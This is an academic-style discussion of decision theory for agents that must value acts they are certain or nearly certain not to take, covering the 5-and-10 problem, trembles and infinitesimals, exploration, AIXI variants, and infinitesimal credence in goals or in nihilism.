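### Valuing an act the agent is certain to reject

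In evidential decision theory, the value of an act is its expected utility conditional on the agent performing it. Suppose an agent cares only about money and can take either a $10 note or a $5 note. It should compare its expected utility given each choice. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, points out that if taking the $10 has the higher value, a perfectly rational agent has probability zero of taking the $5. The value of taking the $5 is then undefined, so the agent can't make the comparison that was supposed to explain its choice.

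One reply is that nobody is perfectly rational, so there is always some chance of a mistake. Pruss doubts this, since someone choosing between a doughnut and a year of torture may have no chance of choosing the torture. He also objects that Good's theorem, on which free information doesn't make an agent's choices worse on average, is false for agents that make mistakes. To apply it, we need to make sense of an agent that is certain to maximise expected utility. He thinks we could probably extend the theorem to a limit of agents that make fewer and fewer mistakes, but would rather not have to.

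Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reach the same problem by thinking about artificial agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent that knows its own source code and can work out everything that follows from it already knows what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant think this shows that we don't understand what it means to ask what would happen if an agent acted differently, even when the agent only has to pick the larger sum of money. They aren't predicting that real machines will get stuck this way.

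Game theorists deal with unchosen acts by supposing that players sometimes "tremble" and choose them by mistake, and Hammond represents the probabilities of these trembles directly as infinitesimals. If the agent takes the $5 with probability ε and nothing else changes when it does, the value of taking the $5 is 5ε/ε = 5, so the agent can now see that the $10 is better.

### Slips that come with something else

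The repair fails if something else does change. Suppose the agent is sure to take the $10, but thinks that if it took the $5, it would almost certainly be in a world where someone had also given it a bonus of $100:

| What happens | Probability | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $10, no bonus | 1 − ε | $10 |
| Takes $5, bonus | ε − ε² | $105 |
| Takes $5, no bonus | ε² | $5 |

Conditional on taking the $5, the agent expects $105 − $100ε. It therefore judges the $5 better, even though taking it does nothing to bring about the bonus. The bonus has only an infinitesimal unconditional probability, but the agent values the act by assuming that it takes the $5, and under that assumption the bonus is almost certain.

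An agent that knows its own decision rule couldn't hold these beliefs for long, because it would act on its calculation, take the $5 and find no bonus. The opposite mistake is more stable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will take the left path. It thinks it would take the right path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, which would have many other bad consequences, so it goes left. If that is its only reason, its reasoning is mistaken, but it never finds out because it never takes the right path. Similarly, an agent that expected to take the $10 only if damage had already cost it $100 would value taking the $10 at −$90 and always take the $5.

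Causal decision theory avoids both mistakes by holding fixed the probabilities of everything the act doesn't affect. The bonus then keeps its infinitesimal probability whichever note the agent takes, and the $5 is worth only infinitesimally more than $5. Deliberately choosing at random also avoids the mistakes if the random choice has a positive real probability. If a random device makes the agent take the $5 one time in a thousand, nearly all the cases where it takes the $5 have nothing to do with the bonus.

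| Method | Value of taking $5 | Value of taking $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional on an infinitesimal tremble | about $105 | $10 |
| Causal | about $5 | about $10 |
| Conditional, with random choice once in a thousand times | about $5 | about $10 |

If the random choice also had infinitesimal probability, the answer would depend on the relative sizes of the infinitesimals. If a random slip and a slip with the bonus were equally likely, taking the $5 would be worth about $55. So the agent needs both a positive probability of taking the $5 and the right account of why it would take it.

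### Devices for artificial agents

Researchers have proposed several ways for an artificial agent to evaluate acts it won't perform. One is to replace probabilities with logical proofs. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note by searching for a proof of what it gets for taking each. If it finds a proof that the $5 brings more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5.

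To see why, let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

1. Suppose the agent can prove P. It then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
2. It doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The second half of P is therefore true as well.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this too.
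4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Causal decision theory doesn't have this problem, but Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* notes that it applies oddly to an agent in a deterministic world. To imagine the agent taking the other note, we have to imagine a physical law being broken, which might have consequences beyond the choice of note.

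Another device is exploration, in which the agent sometimes acts at random to learn what each act does. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* applies it to an agent that relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of market. Without exploration, a rich trader in the market can bet that taking the $10 would be terrible. The agent then takes the $5, which cancels the bet, so the trader never loses money. If the agent explores with a small real probability, some of these bets are settled, the trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time.

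Exploration is risky when one of the acts could be disastrous. *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT part 1* gives the example of doors that might hide monsters able to destroy the universe. An agent that never opens one may never learn that they are safe, but opening one at random would be mad.

Exploration can also mislead an agent because a random act can have different results from the same act done deliberately. Suppose the agent gets a modest reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5. If the predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, its prediction doesn't change on the rare occasions when the agent picks at random. The agent learns that taking the $10 always brings a little more than taking the $5, so it settles on the $10 and misses the larger reward. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a job applicant whose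 source code the interviewer can read. The applicant might gain from a single theft that no one could predict, but it won't get the job if its policy is to steal.

Taylor proposes a method that needs no actual exploration. Her agent asks an oracle which of two acts gives it the higher probability of success. To fix the oracle's answers about acts of probability zero, she takes the limit of a sequence of cases in which every act has a positive probability. She proves that the agent always takes the $10. The agent can be certain of taking the $5 and have a low estimate for the $10 without contradiction only when taking the $10 has probability exactly zero, because any positive probability gives the right estimate.

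This solution works well when only the money depends on the act, but it doesn't control what else is true when the agent slips. A comment on *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT part 1* makes this point about Taylor's method, noting that the conditional probabilities exist but concern very rare events in which agents may behave insanely.

Slips can also be a problem when the agent has to choose twice. In an example from Hammond, whoever moves first can stop, for a payoff of 1, or continue. If the first mover continues, the second can take a payoff of 2 or nothing. Hammond has two players with the same interests, but they could be two stages of one agent. Suppose the agent's slips are correlated:

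| First stage | Plan for second stage | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Take 2 | 1 − ε − 2ε² | 1 |
| Continue | Take nothing | ε | 0 |
| Continue | Take 2 | ε² | 2 |
| Stop | Take nothing | ε² | 1 |

The agent expects about 2ε given that it continues, so it stops. It expects slightly more than 1 given that it plans to take 2, so it keeps that plan. It would make the right choice at the second stage but never gets there, because in most cases where it slips at the first stage, it also slips at the second. Taylor at first thought her method avoided trouble with sequences of choices, but later added a note that it sometimes doesn't.

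Hammond requires chance moves at different points in a decision tree to be independent, arguing that the tree should already include anything that would link them. If the agent slips with probability ε at each stage, independently of the other, continuing is worth 2(1 − ε) and the agent continues. Independence is a reasonable assumption about trembling hands, but it is less plausible when the same program runs on the same damaged hardware at both stages.

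An agent could also predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses cover both its actions and its observations. Its prior gives every finite sequence of actions a positive probability, so no action has an undefined value. But AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, and the usual learning guarantees don't carry over to them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong with this approach, not a proposed solution.

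### Never taking the forbidden action

An agent's whole future conduct can also be a rare hypothesis. Alexander and Pedersen (2024), in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, imagine an agent that spends eternity in the Garden of Eden. Its total reward is 1 if it never takes a forbidden action and 0 if it ever does. Agent A takes the forbidden action with probability 0.0001 per cent on each turn, and agent B with probability 99.999 per cent. This is the chance that each is still innocent after a given number of turns:

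| Turns | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 | 1 in 10^5 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 1 in 10^50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 1 in 10^5,000,000 |

Both chances shrink to zero, so both agents have an expected reward of zero, although A behaves far better. If we treat each sequence of chances as a hyperreal number, both agents have positive infinitesimal expected rewards and A's is larger. A is ahead after any number of turns, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of ultrafilter.

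Alexander and Pedersen use the case to criticise a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter. The measure adds up an agent's expected rewards across all suitable computable environments, with more weight on those that a shorter program can describe. The length of the program depends on the choice of universal computer. Alexander and Pedersen choose one that gives nearly every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which all rewards have the opposite sign. A and B ignore their rewards, so these pairs cancel out. Only the Garden and its mirror image have different weights, so each agent's intelligence is a quarter of its expected reward in the Garden. That expected reward is zero for both agents, so the measure scores them equally, whereas hyperreal values rank A above B.

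The paper presents this as evidence that an accurate measure of intelligence may need infinitesimals. It conjectures that similar ties occur with more familiar computers, but the sums are too hard to calculate. The example shows that real numbers can miss a difference, but it relies on a specially chosen computer to make that difference the only one that matters.

Infinitesimals also don't fully capture how much better A is. An agent choosing which of the two to become would choose B if B came with a guaranteed millionth of a unit of reward. A seems much better because it stays innocent for about a million turns on average, whereas B usually fails on its first. We could represent this difference with ordinary numbers by rewarding each innocent turn. A third agent, which starts with A's error rate and halves it every turn, also comes out ahead with ordinary numbers. Its chance of ever taking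 the forbidden action is less than 0.0002 per cent, so its expected reward is almost 1.

### Uncertainty about one's own goals

An agent may also be unsure what its goals are. People are often unsure what is worth doing, and Demski and Garrabrant discuss machines that have to learn their designers' goals, or that discover a goal relies on a mistaken picture of the world. Philosophers have written a great deal about uncertainty between moral theories but very little about infinitesimal credence in one's own goals, so conclusions about that case are extensions of the general theory of choice, and nobody has debated them separately.

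Suppose an agent has credence 1 − ε that its utility function is u and credence ε that it is v. The expected utility of an act a is:

(1 − ε) × u(a) + ε × v(a)

Like other hypotheses of infinitesimal probability, v can determine the choice if the acts tie under u, if the stakes under v are infinite, or if the agent gets evidence that had infinitesimal probability.

Suppose u values only the number of parcels a robot delivers today, and v values only clean streets. Once the robot has delivered every parcel, it should spend the rest of the day picking up litter. Its options then all tie on u, because nothing it does after its last delivery affects the number of parcels delivered. But it shouldn't stop for litter before then if this would reduce the expected number of deliveries by even a billionth.

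Some goals seem to involve infinite stakes. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) gives the example of a robot surgeon that should put avoiding a patient's death above everything else. There might be an endless list of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. Real numbers can't represent this, because if each step down the list adds at least some fixed amount to the penalty, the total eventually exceeds any finite penalty for death.

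A very large finite reward isn't always a good substitute for an infinite one. In another of Alexander's examples, a red button always pays 1, while a blue button pays an infinite reward on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing otherwise. If we replace the infinite reward with a million, the blue button will eventually take more than a million presses between rewards, so the agent will switch to the red one.

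If an agent has infinitesimal credence ε in a utility function v, it's unclear what would make the stakes under v infinite. Multiplying all of v's values by 1/ε makes v as important as u in the agent's decisions, but leaves v's ranking of acts and gambles unchanged. The agent therefore can't determine from that ranking alone whether v can outweigh u, and needs a way to compare the two utility scales.

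The agent's own behaviour can also be evidence about its goals, which brings back the problem with slips. Suppose the $5 and $10 notes are worth 5 and 10 under u, but the $5 note is worth 20 under v, which would lead the agent to take it. Suppose also that the agent takes the $5 by accident with probability only ε². Given that it takes the $5, the agent is almost certain that v is its utility function. If it follows evidential decision theory, it therefore values the act at about 20, and takes the $5 because doing so is evidence for v. It should instead value each act using its present credences in u and v, which make the $5 worth only infinitesimally more than 5.

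### Wagering against nihilism

A rare goal v has the most influence when, on the leading hypothesis, nothing the agent does matters. Every act then has the same value under the leading utility function u, so the expected values of two acts a and b differ by ε × (v(a) − v(b)), where ε is the agent's credence in v. The agent should therefore do exactly what it would do if it were certain of v. If its credence in v were zero, it would have no reason to prefer any act over another.

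Jacob Ross made a similar argument with ordinary credences in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006). He distinguishes believing a theory from accepting it as a guide to action. Someone might think it likely that no act is better than any other, but that theory gives them no reason to choose one act over another. They should therefore reject it as a guide and act on theories that rank some acts above others. The argument doesn't depend on how likely those theories are, so it should also work if their probability is infinitesimal.

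In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), William MacAskill criticised the assumption that a nihilist must think all acts have the same value. If there are no facts about value, the value of every act is undefined, and so is any expected value that includes it. This would affect anyone who gives nihilism any credence, including someone almost certain that kindness is good. Regularity makes the problem worse, because an agent that considers nihilism possible can't give it a credence of zero.

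We could avoid the average by counting one act as preferable to another if some theory the agent takes seriously ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. MacAskill objects that this principle leads to cycles. Suppose one theory ranks A above B and makes no other comparison, a second ranks only B above C, and a third ranks only C above A. The agent should then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. That is a good reason to reject the principle in general. But there is no cycle when the only alternative to nihilism is a single theory that ranks every act consistently, so the objection doesn't show that the wager fails in that case.

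With a single alternative, the agent also doesn't need to compare utilities across theories, since multiplying v by any positive number leaves its ranking the same. With two alternatives, the agent may need to. Suppose it has credence 2ε in a theory on which keeping a promise is better by 1 unit, and ε in one on which breaking it is better by k units. The agent should break the promise if k is more than 2, but k depends on the unit chosen for each theory, which is arbitrary. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that we can't compare the judgements of different ethical theories at all.

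In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord suggest scaling theories that aren't comparable so that their values have the same variance across the options. If the agent scaled its possible goals this way over finitely many acts, no rare goal could have infinite stakes relative to an ordinary one. A utility function that values every act equally has zero variance and can't be scaled up, but it can't affect the choice either.

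The wager is also fragile because the leading hypothesis may give slight weight to something such as the agent's own comfort. Comfort would then decide every choice between options that differ in it, however much the choice matters under the rare goals.

AIXI raises a question similar to how to value nihilism, because some of its hypotheses predict only the beginning of the future and then stop. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares treating the missing predictions as the agent's death with treating them as ignorance. In one example, an agent can get a reward of 1 per turn safely, or 2 per turn with a 1/2 chance each turn that everything ends before it receives the reward. The first turn's reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, and so on. If an ending is worth nothing, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. If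 the agent instead rescaled its probabilities to ignore endings, the risky policy would be worth 2. So the agent's choice can depend on whether it values the missing futures at zero or excludes them.

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on learning theory, treats some hypotheses as sets of probability functions. The agent values an act under each such hypothesis by its worst-case expected value, then averages these values, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. Suppose it gives 95 per cent to an ordinary gambling game and 5 per cent to a hypothesis on which anything could happen, including a meteor that kills it. In the worst case the meteor strikes whatever the agent does, so that hypothesis gives every act the same value and doesn't affect its choice. A standard Bayesian would ignore a hypothesis only if every act had the same expected value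 under it, but an infra-Bayesian can also ignore one on which its acts might matter, as long as the worst-case value is the same for every act.

If the agent has no probabilities for the two hypotheses and compares acts by their worst case across both, nihilism may still affect its choice. Suppose two acts are worth 10 and 4 under v, and nihilism gives both a value of c. If c is 0, both acts have a worst case of 0 and the agent has no preference. If c is 7, the worst cases are 7 and 4, and the agent prefers the first act. So the agent has to decide how good it would be for nothing to matter, which it doesn't have to do in the probabilistic version of the wager.

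### Learning when the truth has a prior of zero

If an agent gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of zero, ordinary evidence can't raise that probability. The agent can still learn something useful if one of its other hypotheses is close to the truth, but Demski and Garrabrant note that its opinions may swing back and forth forever and that its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad.

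For example, suppose an agent is certain that a coin has some fixed bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. In fact the coin produces 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. By the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome it has just seen, and the next run contains only the other outcome. More data never fixes this, because each new run is longer than all the earlier ones combined.

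Even a tiny positive real prior on the true pattern would be enough. After 63 tosses, the exact results are about 1.8 × 10^18 times more likely under the doubling pattern than under the agent's original assumptions. If the pattern started with a probability of one in a trillion, the odds are now about 1.8 million to 1 in its favour. A probability that started out infinitesimal would still be infinitesimal after any finite number of tosses.

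Demski and Garrabrant describe a general guarantee about an agent's prediction losses. The loss on each prediction is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability the agent gave to what happened. The agent's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the logarithm of 1 divided by the hypothesis's prior. With base-2 logarithms, a prior of 1/1,024 limits the extra loss to 10, however many predictions the agent makes. With an infinitesimal prior ε, 1/ε and its logarithm are both infinite, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any finite extra loss.

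As with the numbers on the doors, an infinitesimal prior helps only if the evidence also had infinitesimal probability, and an ordinary chance of error usually rules that out.

The same goes for learning about goals. Suppose a machine is trying to find out what its owner wants, and expects the owner to give a mistaken instruction 1 per cent of the time. The owner then gives ten instructions in a row that contradict the machine's view of the goal. If mistakes are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 1 in 10^20. If the machine started with a credence of one in a million in the owner's real goal, and that goal made the instructions certain, the odds are now 10^14 to 1 in its favour. If it started with an infinitesimal credence, it will still attribute all ten to error. A designer who wants the machine to correct its view of the goal therefore has to give the alternatives ordinary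 positive probabilities.
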